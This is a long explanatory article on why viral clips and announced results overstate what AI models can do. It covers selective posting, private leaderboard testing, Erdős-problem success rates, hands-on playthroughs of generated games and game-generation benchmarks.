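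Rosenthal also gave a way to work out how many hidden failures a conclusion can survive. Each study has a Z score, which is the distance of its result from "no effect", measured in standard errors. To combine k studies, add up their Z scores and divide by the square root of k. The combined result is significant at the one-sided 5% level if it exceeds 1.645. Now suppose the drawers hold X more studies that found no effect on average. They add nothing to the sum, but the divisor grows to the square root of k + X, so the conclusion holds until X reaches

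(sum of Z)² / 2.706 − k.

Ten studies with a Z score of 2 each would remain statistically significant when combined with up to about 138 unpublished studies that average no effect. If nobody believes that many exist, the finding is fairly safe. Fewer would overturn it if the unpublished studies tended to show the opposite effect.

A 2009 review of clinical trials, quoted on the University of Texas site *Common Misteaks*, concluded that trials with positive findings are published "more often, and more quickly" than the rest. The same probably happens with demonstrations in the week after a model's launch. Someone whose game turns out well can post it within an hour, while someone whose game fails may spend days wondering whether the prompt was at fault.

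### Two feeds that look alike

Suppose 100 striking clips of games appear in that first week. They could come from 200 people, half of whom succeeded, or from 10,000 people, 1% of whom succeeded. If each person ran the model once and posted the result only if it succeeded, the feed would look the same in both cases, and the caption "first try, one prompt" would be true of every clip.

Selective posting takes away much of the value of an honest "first try" label. A first-try success is 10 to 1 evidence for a model that succeeds half the time over one that succeeds one time in twenty, but only if the viewer would also have heard about a failure. If a friend promises in advance to make one run and report the result whatever happens, her success is evidence of that strength. The same success found by scrolling is very weak evidence, because a large enough crowd would have produced some first-try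 successes with either model. More clips don't help unless the viewer has some idea of how many people tried, since a popular model can easily fill a feed with more good games than a better model that few people use.

In practice some people do post failures, and sites don't show all posts equally often. The combined effect is easiest to calculate in odds:

odds of success in the feed = true odds × posting ratio × viewing ratio.

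The posting ratio is how many times more likely people are to post a success than a failure. The viewing ratio is how many times more views a posted success gets than a posted failure. If a model succeeds on 10% of runs, the true odds of success are 1 to 9. If people post 50% of their successes and 2% of their failures, the posting ratio is 25 and about 74% of posts show a success. If the site ranks posts by likes and shares, and each success gets ten times as many views as each failure, the viewing ratio is 10 and successes make up about 97% of what people see.

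These ratios are invented, but the mathematician Terence Tao has described both filters in mathematics. He wrote that people and companies have little incentive to report that an AI tool made no progress on an open problem, and that if they do report it, the post is less likely to go viral.

### Who gains from a good result

Most hobbyists gain only attention from a popular clip, but some people who post have money at stake. Matt Shumer, who made Claude of Duty, is an AI investor. Astrocade, which supplied the figures on its own audience growth, runs the site where people make the games. Such interests give people a reason to post successes promptly and leave out failures. They don't make the evidence false, though, and Shumer published his prompt so that others could try it.

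The companies that make the models have the most to gain. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an essay based on a lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao (2026) argues that the industry's finances reward results that are easy to demonstrate, quote and measure. He complains that much of the public evidence leaves out the number of attempts, the human help and the computing cost.

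OpenAI's August announcement, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, presented new results on ten problems and put the cost of the tokens needed to find the solutions at roughly $2,000. Willison noticed that OpenAI hadn't said how many problems it had spent money on without solving, so readers could not work out the total cost of its attempts.

Selection can also happen after a company has published everything. In 2026 Anthropic tested how often Claude Mythos could turn bugs in the Firefox browser into a working attack. The model succeeded in 72% of attempts, against a test version that lacked some of the browser's defences. Nearly all of these successes used the same two bugs, and the rate fell to 4.4% when Anthropic removed them. At least one admiring write-up reported the 72% figure without mentioning the lower one.

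The 4.4% result should be reported alongside the 72% result, whatever the company's motives. Some critics conclude that everything an AI company publishes about its models is advertising. But a company that cared only about sales would be unlikely to have run the second Firefox test, and long documents about a product's dangers and its maker's mistakes are unlikely to help sell software to businesses. The critics can answer that alarming reports attract investors too.

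Companies also choose who gets to use a model first. Shy Kids made *Air Head* with early access to Sora, and OpenAI then showed the film on its own site. Under the US Federal Trade Commission's endorsement guides, people who promote a product should disclose any connection with the seller that could affect their credibility and that the audience wouldn't expect. Free products and early access can count as such connections. But a creator can follow the guides by writing "OpenAI gave me early access" and still post the best of fifty clips without saying how many they made.

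### Twenty-seven private models

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found selective reporting in Chatbot Arena, one of the most closely watched public rankings, even though an outsider collects the results. Visitors to the site type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model, adjusted for the strength of its opponents.

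The researchers examined data from two million of these contests and found that an unstated policy let a few companies privately test many versions of a model and publish only the best. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon benefited most. In one month before Meta released Llama 4, the researchers counted 27 private Meta models on the site. They also found that nothing guaranteed that the version on the leaderboard was the one the public could use.

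In one simulation, choosing the best of ten versions raised a company's score by about 100 points. A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of the votes between them.

Such a gain can have two parts. One is luck, since a score based on a limited number of votes contains some error, and the highest of many scores has probably benefited from it. If 27 identical models each had a score with a standard error of 10 points, the top one would appear about 20 points better than it was. Collecting new votes after the release would remove this part. The other part is real, because the company has found a version that voters prefer. It can still mislead people comparing companies if one picked from 27 versions and another submitted its only one.

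Private testing also gives companies data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared about 30%. When they raised the proportion of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test drawn from Arena prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. A company with many private models can therefore choose the one that happened to score highest and also train later models on what Arena visitors like.

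The Arena's operators rejected the charge of unfairness and said that any developer was welcome to submit more models. This is a weak defence if some developers don't know that they can. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena. They learned about the private testing only when they asked the operators why one of their models was getting so few votes. Their conflict of interest, which they disclose, is a reason to check their analysis, but it doesn't account for the 27 models tested privately.

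"The Leaderboard Illusion" mainly proposes that the Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private versions. It also suggests a public limit on private testing, such as three versions at a time. Publishing every score would let everyone see that a company had tested 27 models, though it would not prevent the company from doing so.

### The Erdős problems get a denominator

Mathematics offers an example of what happens when people do count the failures. A website by Thomas Bloom, of the University of Manchester, lists over a thousand problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős and marks each as open or solved. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke explain in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) that "open" roughly means that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and didn't find one. A problem marked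 open may therefore already have been solved.

Sawhney had asked ChatGPT about one open problem, and it gave him a reference to a solution. According to Scientific American, he and Sellke, who had recently gone to work for OpenAI, then used it to find lost solutions to nine others. These literature searches were useful, but OpenAI initially overstated the result. Mentat's *The redemption proof* (2026) recounts that in October 2025 the company claimed its model had "solved" ten open problems. Within days Bloom pointed out that the solutions were already in print. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing, and the OpenAI executive who had made the claim deleted his post.

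The ten successes were at a different task, so counting failures would not have corrected this claim. But soon afterwards models began to produce proofs of their own, and then the number of attempts mattered. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported one such proof, which Tao called perhaps the clearest case so far. It also described a new database, by Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven, that records both failed and successful attempts, with a success rate of 1% to 2%.

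A problem's age can also make solving it look more impressive. In The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*, Tao warned that a problem open for fifty years has not necessarily resisted fifty years of effort, since often nobody has seriously tried to solve it.

The fullest count comes from Google DeepMind. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran an agent called Aletheia on all 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open in December 2025. The agent checked its own answers and sent those that might be correct to mathematicians, who graded all except 12 that were too ambiguous to mark.

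| Stage | Problems | Share of the 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted | 700 | 100% |
| Possibly correct, according to the agent | 212 | 30% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 9% |
| Correct answer to the intended question | 13 | 1.9% |
| Apparently new, at least in part | 4 | 0.6% |

A press release could have announced 63 correct solutions to open Erdős problems. Fifty of those answered a question that Erdős had not meant to ask, often because a definition was ambiguous or the site had copied the problem wrongly. Of the remaining 13, nine were already solved in the literature, which left four new solutions. An earlier count had nine new solutions, and each correction lowered it as experts searched further. The researchers thought that none of the four deserved a research paper by itself, and that some were at the level of student exercises.

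Even 13 out of 700 isn't a success rate for proofs. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that the 13 include both new solutions and old ones found in the literature, and that nobody had established that all 700 problems were really open. The rate could also understate what Aletheia could do, because nobody had given it the site's conventions about definitions, and the mathematicians didn't have time to read the 488 answers it had rejected itself.

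Feng and colleagues published these figures on Tao's advice. They add that people who argue that AI is speeding up science tend to count the tasks it did faster and leave out the hours experts spend on its wrong answers. In their study, mathematicians graded about 15 answers for each one that correctly addressed the intended problem.

### How quickly the count went out of date

Figures from a year ago are of very little use for judging current models. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a famous claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Bloom, who had corrected the company in October, was among the mathematicians who verified the disproof. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) lists further results, including a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July. In November the mathematician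 Levent Alpöge announced that he had found, with Claude, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, probably the best-known problem in mathematics. He released the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and it is reportedly about 17 million lines long.

A mathematician who wonders whether a model will solve her own problem still needs to know how many problems it was tried on, and disclosure of that number has improved. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an internal model on 6 October, in 372 groups. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. If each group settled one problem, the success rate would be about 9%. According to Liu, about half the manuscripts were unverified at release, and within days OpenAI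 had withdrawn three and revised fourteen. The result is still far better than the rates of the previous winter, though OpenAI chose these problems and they may have been easier or harder than Bloom's.

Models can only be compared properly on problems fixed in advance. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe announced solutions as "a numerator without a denominator". Bloom picked the 68 conjectures that seemed hardest and most interesting among those still open in August 2026. Five models each got one attempt at every conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra settled two, and the other four models settled none.

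Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets, and reported these separately. Astra settled five of the 68 conjectures at least once. It settled one in all six attempts and another in all four, but two others in only one attempt out of three. The cheapest successful attempts at the five cost $1,586 altogether, while all the attempts together cost over $220,000. Reporting only the cheapest successes would have made the work look more than a hundred times cheaper than it was.

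### Failures go viral too

In *The Edge of Mathematics*, an interview for The Atlantic, Tao told Wong that one big crowd badly wants AI success stories and an "equal and opposite crowd" wants to dismiss all progress. The second crowd also leaves out results that don't suit it. Once a model is good, its successes become boring and its failures become funny, so people become more likely to post a failure than a success.

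If a model gets a simple question right 95% of the time, and people are 50 times as likely to post a ridiculous mistake as an ordinary correct answer, about 72% of the posts will show the model failing. Viral posts of this kind inspired *Humanity's First Exam*, yet the five best models each answered at least 96% of its questions correctly on a single try. If a thousand people ask a model a question that it answers correctly 97% of the time, about thirty of them will get a wrong answer. Screenshots of those answers will be genuine but unrepresentative, like the hobbyist's snowboarding clip.

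A screenshot of a failure usually omits the same details as a clip of a success. The model may be an old or free one, the prompt may be vague, and the person may have tried ten questions before finding one the model got wrong. "AI still can't do this" is a claim about all models and all reasonable prompts, so it needs much more evidence than "this model got this wrong". Sceptics should ask how many runs were behind a bad game as well as a good one.

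Careful tests can understate ability too. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, an answer counts only if the model writes the whole proof in Lean. A model may find a correct argument but use up its budget translating it or rebuilding standard results that Lean's library lacks, so Adamczewski and Bloom warn that the scores may be substantially too low. In the main results, they also gave Astra no credit for a third conjecture it settled on its first attempt, because the solution cost $405.

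The choice of problems can matter more than any of this. Tao describes another controlled test, First Proof, in which mathematicians contributed ten problems they had solved in their own research but never posted online. Four AI systems available in May 2026 tried them, and expert referees graded the answers. Seven of the ten problems received a passing answer from at least one system. Astra, a later model, settled only 3% of Bloom's conjectures on its first attempt. The results of both tests included the failures, and someone could quote either figure as the rate at which AI solves research problems. But the First Proof problems all had short proofs that a mathematician had already found, while Bloom chose conjectures that nobody had settled.

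## Checking a claim by playing the software

A viewer who doubts a claim about a game can check it with a playthrough, which means playing the game under ordinary conditions, to the end where possible, to find out what works. A playthrough can test what a clip implies about the program, for example that a slope has a finish line or that two people can race. It can't show how many other games the maker discarded or how many messages to the model this one took.

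Software testers call unscripted testing of this kind exploratory testing. According to the British government's 2016 guide *Exploratory testing*, the only tools a tester really needs are a pen and paper. The hard part is getting the right version and playing it in a way that would expose its faults.

### Getting the version in the clip

On 14 January 2026 Cursor, which makes a coding tool, published a post about AI agents that had run for nearly a week and written over a million lines of code for a web browser. The post included a video and a link to the code. In *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, a programmer writing as embedding-shapes (2026) described trying to build the browser from that code. The build stopped with 34 errors. None of the previous hundred saved versions built cleanly either, and Cursor hadn't named one that did. The programmer concluded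 that the code was very far from a functional browser and had apparently never built.

A week later that verdict looked too harsh. *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026) described a demonstration by Lin, the engineer behind the project. The browser loaded usable pages from GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN, though a little slowly. JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, was off because the browser's engine for it didn't work yet. Lin explained that the agents could save versions with small errors and fix them a few versions later, because checking every version would have slowed the work. At the peak, about 2,000 agents worked at once. The project had nearly 30,000 saved versions by then, so a hundred of them was a small sample.

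Neither test shows whether the browser worked when Cursor made its video. The programmer may have tried the wrong versions, and Lin may have shown a better one than existed on 14 January. Cursor could have prevented the argument by naming the version shown in the video, as the programmer had asked.

The maker of a browser game can replace the file behind a link at any time. If a player finds on Thursday that the left edge of the slope in a snowboarding game is solid, it may not have been solid in a clip from Monday. Many of these games are a single file, so a player can save a copy before starting and note the date. If the game depends on a server, the date may be the only record the player can keep.

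### Writing down the claim first

Before playing, the tester should list what the claim implies. For the snowboarding clip, the tester might write that the game starts in an ordinary browser, the rider can turn and jump, the run has an end, a crash has some consequence, and the player can start again. The caption doesn't mention a second slope, so a missing one isn't a fault. Without a list, testers can adjust their standards to fit the opinion they already hold.

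*Session-Based Test Management* (Bach, 2000) describes how a professional team organised this kind of testing. Each session lasted about 90 minutes without interruption and had a written mission, such as analysing one menu of a map program. It produced a sheet that somebody else could review, with the tester's name, the starting time, what the tester had tried, the faults and any open questions. Testers could leave the mission to follow up something strange, but they recorded how much of the session this took.

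The player then starts fresh, with no saved progress or developer commands, and uses the controls an ordinary player would use. The session should include attempts to win, to lose, to restart and to leave the route in the clip. For the snowboarding game, the log might look like this:

| Minutes in | What the player did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steered to the left edge | The rider fell through the snow |
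| 4 | Crashed on purpose, then restarted | The old score stayed on the screen |
| 11 | Rode to the bottom | The race ended properly |
| 26 | Kept playing without a break | The picture became jerky |
| 31 | Jumped to the night slope with a developer command | The slope loaded and worked |

The times show how much each fault matters. Nearly everyone will run into the fault at the left edge, but few people will play for 26 minutes. The times also show whether the player was still finding new faults when the session ended, in which case there are probably more.

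A very bad game can still produce a short list of faults, because a tester who needs an hour to get past a broken menu will report one fault and never see the rest of the game. Bach points out that a tester who spends half a session investigating bugs could otherwise have done twice as much testing.

The last row of the log records a shortcut. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) distinguishes reaching a point in a game from judging what happens there. Jumping straight to a point saves time but skips the path to it, so the player has learned that the night slope works but not whether anyone can unlock it.

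If the game copies an existing one, the player can try the same move in both. *SWE-Game* made comparisons of this kind and found that one agent reproduced a game's general appearance without working progression, while another produced a route that worked but looked much less like the original. Without an original to compare against, a player has to guess whether an odd rule is a mistake or a design choice.

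### More than one player

Two players will usually find more faults than one, but how many more depends on who they are. Nielsen (1992), in *Finding Usability Problems Through Heuristic Evaluation*, gave three groups of people a printed dialogue from a telephone banking service and asked them to find its faults, of which there were 16. On average, a computer science student found 22% of them, a usability specialist 41%, and a usability specialist who also knew telephone systems 60%.

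Together, any two or three of the people with both kinds of expertise found between 81% and 90% of the faults. Five students found only 51%, because they mostly noticed the same obvious ones. If each student had noticed a random 22% of the faults, five of them would have found 71%. About two thirds of the students noticed that an error message came far too late, but none noticed that the service used "press" and "enter" for the same action.

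The percentages come from one short dialogue on paper, so they won't carry over to games, but the pattern probably will. Five friends who have never played a snowboarding game will all report a hole in the slope, but it may take someone who knows the genre to notice that landing a jump backwards earns no points.

### Two card games in a terminal

METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, published a good example of a playthrough in March. One of its researchers was looking for tasks too hard for current agents and had a model rebuild two popular card games. In *Slay the Spire*, the player climbs a tower, fighting monsters with a growing deck of cards. In *Balatro*, the player scores poker hands, with joker cards that change the scoring.

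The versions the model had to build were much smaller than the real games. Each ran in a text-only terminal window. The *Slay the Spire* version only had to include one of the game's four characters, and the *Balatro* version one of its 15 decks. Neither needed saved games, settings or unlockable content. The originals also suited a model because they are turn-based, have exact rules, convey most information through text and have detailed fan wikis. Even so, the researcher guessed that an experienced software engineer would need a few months to do the task, and expected the model to fail.

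Claude Opus 4.6 worked in a very simple agent loop, with internet access and a budget of 60 million tokens. It used 26 million on *Slay the Spire*, which cost about $20, and 4.4 million on *Balatro*, which cost about $6. Nearly all of these tokens were text the model reread. It wrote fewer than 200,000 tokens for each game.

The researcher then played each game for around two hours. Both were mostly playable, with many faults. Fights in *Slay the Spire* felt very recognisable, though a few cards had slightly wrong effects and an enemy called Time Eater did not "eat time". The shop offered six cards instead of the original's seven, and let the player pay to remove two cards in one visit, when the rules allow one. Some potions and many events were missing, and some relics (items with lasting effects) did nothing. The worst part was the map, which was extremely clunky and didn't show clearly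 which places connected.

In *Balatro*, the researcher noticed no major mistakes in how jokers changed the score. The faults were mostly in rarer situations. A voucher that should guarantee a particular card in a pack instead filled the whole pack with it. The shop sold two vouchers per stage instead of one, a card called The Fool didn't work, and in one kind of pack the player couldn't read the jokers' full descriptions.

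Only someone who knows the original games would notice most of these faults, since a newcomer would have no reason to expect a seventh card in the shop. The researcher loves both games and had an exact reference for every rule. Claude Code also helped find some of the larger mistakes in *Slay the Spire*, so the list didn't come from play alone.

Skipping a round in *Balatro* should earn a reward called a tag, but in the copy it did nothing. The researcher had forgotten to ask for tags, and in the note counted this mainly as a failure of the prompt. Someone checking a stranger's game can tell whether the prompt or the model was at fault only if the maker has published the prompt.

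The researcher played one run of *Balatro* to the point where the game usually ends. In *Slay the Spire*, the researcher beat the final boss but used some cheats to reach it faster. This win is good evidence that the boss fight works, but weaker evidence that an ordinary player could reach it with a deck strong enough to win.

The version of *Balatro* that METR describes was the model's second attempt. The first version's interface was hard to navigate, so the researcher specified the interface more clearly and ran the task again, without examining the first game closely. This is a small case of both selection and steering, which readers can take into account because the note discloses it.

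After these successes, the researcher asked for all the features of both games. In the first attempts, *Slay the Spire* had obvious flaws in player progression, and a broken interface made *Balatro* unplayable. The note describes five runs in all. Two produced games that were enjoyable for two hours or at least played much like the originals, but someone who saw only a clip of either would not have known about the other three runs.

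The researcher was still surprised by how much worked. One joker in *Balatro* correctly became stronger whenever a lucky card paid out, and another did whenever the player scored two pair. Details like these don't show in a screenshot, so playing the game raised the researcher's opinion of the model as well as exposing its faults. The researcher estimated that reaching the same quality by hand would take two to eight weeks, though some colleagues thought it could be done faster.

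### What two hours of play missed

METR reported in an update on 27 July that the researcher had looked more deeply into *Slay the Spire* and found moderate problems that weren't obvious in March. Most were problems that take a while to appear, or that only an experienced player or someone examining the game closely would notice. The update doesn't list or count them.

Some of this would happen with any large game. Suppose a game has 20 faults, and each appears in one playthrough out of ten because it involves a rare card or event. On average, a tester will encounter about four of them in two playthroughs and about 13 in ten playthroughs. A card game with many rare combinations is close to the worst case for a short test.

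The researcher also claims that models often produce work that seems good at first but will "look worse and worse upon deeper examination", whereas first impressions of human work are much more informative. This may be because human developers usually add polished menus after playing the game many times, so the menus are a sign that somebody has tested the rest. A model can write the menus and the rules in the same hour without playing the game at all, so people who have learned to judge software by its finish will trust a generated game too much.

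This is one researcher's impression, without a matching set of human-made games, but other evidence is consistent with it. *GameCraft-Bench* (2026) scored games on several qualities separately. In games made by Kimi K2.6, the score for art and presentation had a correlation of only 0.11 with the score for functional visuals, which measures whether the screen gives the player useful feedback. (A correlation of 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.) For MiMo-V2.5-Pro, that correlation was 0.26, and the art score had a fairly strong correlation of 0.56 with the score for the game's core mechanics. Good art is therefore some evidence that a game works well, but the strength of that evidence depends on the model.

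*GameXpert-Bench* offers a partial counterexample. Models whose games scored higher on automated functional tests generally also got higher marks from people for visual quality and the experience of play. A stronger model tends to make games that look and work better, so looks help somewhat in comparing models. However, one model's best-looking game may still have an in-game shop that doesn't work.

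Automated checks don't remove the need for a person either. *Playfulness as Feedback for Agentic Game Development* (2026) reports that playing two generated games revealed 19 problems that their existing checks had missed. In a cleaning game, foam hid the object the player had to clean, and the tool icons appeared as empty boxes. The check had passed because it confirmed only that a cleanliness number was changing.

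Several newer models have come out since Opus 4.6, and by October Willison was making games he enjoyed playing, so METR's list of faults doesn't show what a current model would get wrong. But if newer models make fewer obvious mistakes, the remaining ones will take longer to find, and two hours of play may become a weaker test than it was in March.

### The limits of one person's verdict

The note acknowledges that METR had no fixed scoring rubric. "Mostly playable" was one enthusiast's judgment, and a less patient player might have given up at the map. A player fond of the original may also fill in gaps from memory, which makes a confusing copy easier to enjoy.

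*GUI Agents for Continual Game Generation* (2026) used a stricter design, in which three experienced players tested all 200 games in a benchmark without knowing which method had made each one. They marked each item of a written rubric as pass or fail, after practising on three other games whose results the researchers discarded. *Movie2Game-Bench* (2026) instead had ten people complete 100 playthroughs using a 24-item questionnaire, which covered things like the controls and how easily a newcomer can start.

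Verdicts reached with a rubric are easier to compare, but they aren't necessarily correct. In *OCTAVE* (2026), people playing generated games judged that 75.9% of the requirements had been met, while an automated judge working from the source code passed 46.9% of the same requirements. Most of the disagreement came from 81 of the 241 requirements, which a person passed and the automated judge failed. The automated judge may have been too strict, or it may have found faults in the code that the players never ran into. Only one person assessed each game, so the human verdicts couldn't be checked against each other.

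Time is the harder problem. Three people who each spend up to ten minutes on each of 200 games need up to 100 hours in total, and ten minutes is far too short to find the faults METR reported in July. At $15 an hour, the four hours METR's researcher spent playing would cost $60, more than twice the $26 cost of the model's work. *Multi-Label Perceptual Bug Detection in Video Games using Deep Learning* (2026) describes an earlier exploratory testing framework that uncovered 80 bugs, but its developers conceded that relying on human testers made it slow and expensive. Bach's professionals spent only about a third of their working time testing.

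Playthroughs can also be cherry-picked. Bach warns that a persuasive tester could mislead a manager about the work behind a session sheet. A critic can play for three hours, find one glitch and post ten seconds of it, just as the hobbyist posted 25 seconds without one. Publishing the whole log, with the list made beforehand, shows readers how long the glitch took to appear and what worked before it did.

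### Clips with nothing to play

Often the maker publishes no build. Genuine footage still proves that the program did what it shows at least once, and any visible fault is a real fault in that version. Nobody outside the project has checked what the clip leaves out.

The lack of a link to a playable version is weak evidence that a game is fragile. Suppose 60% of makers with a solid game post a link, compared with 20% of makers with a fragile one. Links would be missing for 40% of solid games and 80% of fragile ones, so a fragile game would be twice as likely to lack one. The real figures are unknown, and some makers have good reasons not to release a game. It may use paid services, so strangers could run up the maker's bill, or it may contain another company's characters.

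If the maker won't release the game, viewers can still ask her to play it live and let them choose where to steer and when to restart. This would be better than the clip because viewers would choose the route, although they couldn't feel whether the board responds late.

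## Measuring many generated games by running them

Even a thorough playthrough covers only a game that somebody chose to publish. Benchmarks remove that choice because researchers fix a list of tasks in advance, have each model attempt them, and score the bad games along with the good ones.

*V-GameGym* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured generated games by running them, using a set of 2,219 small games. GPT-5 had the highest overall score, 45 out of 100, the average of 97 for code, 18 for screenshots and 21 for video. The 2026 benchmarks give models more time and better tools, and most also check how the finished games respond to a player.

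### 3D GameDev Arena

Bai and colleagues published the most elaborate of these, 3D GameDev Arena, in November 2026. It has 108 tasks in 14 genres. Each task is based on one part of a popular commercial game, such as a single boss fight or one circuit of a kart racer. The specifications run from 2,500 to 5,100 words.

The agent starts with an empty folder and has to find or generate its own 3D models. It plans, builds and tests the game with no human help. The researchers compared four systems, each an AI model in a coding tool suited to it. The median run took between 2.6 and 7.9 hours, depending on the system, and the longest used 2.13 billion tokens.

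The first evaluation tests the rules. Before any game exists, a separate agent turns the specification into acceptance criteria. For the kart racer, one criterion is that steering while standing still must not charge the booster. Another agent splits each criterion into smaller items, which nobody may change afterward. Fixing the items in advance serves the same purpose as writing down a clip's claims before playing.

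The test code has to be written separately for each game after it is finished, because every agent organises its program differently. If an attack needs a short wind-up, one game may store the wind-up's length as a number, while in another the test has to time it. Agents write these tests and are allowed to correct them, but not the game. An item passes only if all its checks pass. A game's score on each criterion is the fraction of that criterion's items it passes, and the functional score is 100 times the average over the criteria. With two criteria, a game that passed five of seven items on one and all the items on the other would score about 86.

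These tests don't check what appears on the screen, so a game with an invisible rider could pass them. In the second evaluation, a model reads the specification and lists situations that a player should meet, such as the results screen. An agent then plays the game in a browser and records a few frames of each situation. The moment counts as "natural" if ordinary play leads to it, and as "assisted" if the agent has to read or set the game's state directly.

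Only 37% of the recorded moments were natural. The other 63% were assisted, like the night slope that a tester opened with a developer command. Leaving out the assisted moments lowered the playability scores by at most 1.2 points, so the assistance didn't noticeably favour any system. But some of those moments could still come from parts of a game that no player can reach.

A model judges these recordings. For playability, it rates each moment from 1 to 5 on whether actions get a clear response and whether the player can tell what to do next. For presentation, it compares the game side by side with four fixed reference games.

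In the third evaluation, people play two games built for the same task, without knowing which system made which, and vote for the better one. A Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into a strength β for each system. The probability that players prefer system a's game to system b's is

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_a − β_b)).

Equal strengths give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The researchers choose the strengths that best fit the votes, counting a tie or a verdict of "both bad" as half a win for each side. The preference score is a system's average chance of beating the others:

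Preference(a) = 100 / (K − 1) × the sum of P(a beats b) over every other system b,

where K is the number of systems, here four. Unlike the raw share of wins, this score allows for how strong a system's opponents were.

| System | Functional score | 3D presentation | Playability | Planned situations observed | Preference score | Raw share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 64.7 | 57.8 | 68.4 | 91.3 | 69.1 | 62.8 |
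| GPT-6 Astra | 59.4 | 58.5 | 69.5 | 95.8 | 69.2 | 66.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 59.8 | 42.3 | 64.9 | 95.9 | 25.9 | 27.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2 | 23.5 | 54.9 | 93.2 | 35.8 | 30.6 |

The best functional score was 64.7 out of 100. Astra and Kimi nearly tied on function, but solving the formula backwards from the four preference scores suggests that players would choose Astra's game over Kimi's about 82% of the time.

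Bai and colleagues attribute the difference to how the agents tested their work. Nearly two thirds of Kimi's debugging commands were checks that never draw the game on a screen, while about 90% of Sol's and Astra's were full builds, integration tests and live browser checks. This explanation is plausible, but the figures for live browser checks alone don't fit it. These checks made up 17% of Kimi's debugging and 21% of GLM's, against 8% for Sol and 11% for Astra. The cause can't be determined from only four systems, which also differ in model and harness.

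The comparison between Kimi and GLM is more relevant to clips. The automated judge, which saw short silent recordings, scored Kimi 19 points higher than GLM on presentation and 10 points higher on playability, but people who could play for as long as they liked preferred GLM's games. In 86% of games, the agents also did better on menus and clear next steps than on responsive controls, which are much harder for a viewer to judge than menus.

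The preference scores come without vote counts or margins of error, so small differences between them mean little. The functional averages also leave out games that the testers couldn't score, which can inflate a system's score. If a system with a score of 64.7 had produced nothing testable for a quarter of its tasks, counting those as zeros would reduce its score to 48.5.

### Complete games and exact rules

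*GameCraft-Bench*, from June 2026, is stricter about failures, because a project that doesn't launch scores zero. Its 140 tasks use Godot, a free game engine. Each agent must also submit recordings of key presses and mouse movements that demonstrate its game. A program replays them and saves two frames per second, and a model scores the frames against a rubric the agent never saw.

This saves the judge from working out how to play 140 unfamiliar games. But the agent, like the hobbyist who kept to the middle of the slope, chooses the route and could avoid anything broken. The judge also sees only two frames per second, so it can't detect a board that turns a fifth of a second late.

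Core mechanics make up 15% of the score, depth of content 35%, whether the screen informs the player 15%, and art and presentation 35%. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest overall score, 41.46%. It scored 55% for mechanics but only 39% for content and 37% for art, so it was better at making the central activity work than at building a full game around it.

That score doesn't mean 41% of its games worked, because the rubrics reserve full marks for games fit to publish, and a playable but plain game would lose many points. DeepSeek V4 Pro's 2.15% is even easier to misread, because the model often failed to supply valid recordings, which left the judge with nothing to score even when the game launched.

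*Spec2Game* (Cai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested smaller games, such as versions of *Snake* and *Tetris*, in much larger numbers. Fourteen models produced 3,330 projects, and all three attempts at each task counted. The models wrote each game in four files, couldn't go back to a finished file and never ran the program. The scores are therefore for code written without testing, which is no longer how people usually make games with agents.

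In the comparison of all 14 models, 387 of 630 projects passed every basic check, which included running for about five seconds and closing properly. Of those, 87 still scored below 60 for following the specification. The models averaged 81 out of 100 for creating the right objects, 46 for rules and 44 for goals and endings. A short clip mostly shows objects, which these models did best.

*GameCraft-Bench* found mechanics to be the strongest area, while Cai and colleagues found rules to be one of the weakest in *Spec2Game*. These results are compatible because *GameCraft-Bench* gives credit for a working central activity and expects publishable art, while *Spec2Game* checks particular written rules in games that need only simple graphics. A snowboarding game could do well on mechanics in *GameCraft-Bench* because the rider turns and jumps, but lose points in *Spec2Game* because a backwards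 landing earns the wrong score.

*Spec2Game* also gives evidence on whether models depend on familiar designs. Each game has nine variants, each with one main change to the rules or design. Across 90 pairings of model and game, the variants scored lower on average than the basic version in 47 and higher in 43. If the models could only reproduce games they knew, the changes should have lowered scores much more often. However, the basic versions already had some unusual rules, so this isn't a clean comparison between familiar and unfamiliar games.

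Three models did worse with less detail, averaging 69 overall with the full specification and 51 with a minimal description. The judges scored both sets of games against the full specification. Some of the 51 came from producing a program that ran, but the rest suggests that the models guessed a fair amount of what the full specification contained.

### One agent plays and another repairs

Agents can also play a game to improve it before anyone scores it. *GUI Agents for Continual Game Generation*, first released in May 2026, describes a benchmark, PlaytestArena, and a method, Play2Code. Both rely on GUI agents, which see a program's screen and control it with a mouse and keyboard.

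PlaytestArena consists of 200 browser games with 1,548 requirements, such as enemies moving towards the player. GPT-5.5 plays each game and marks every requirement as passed or failed.

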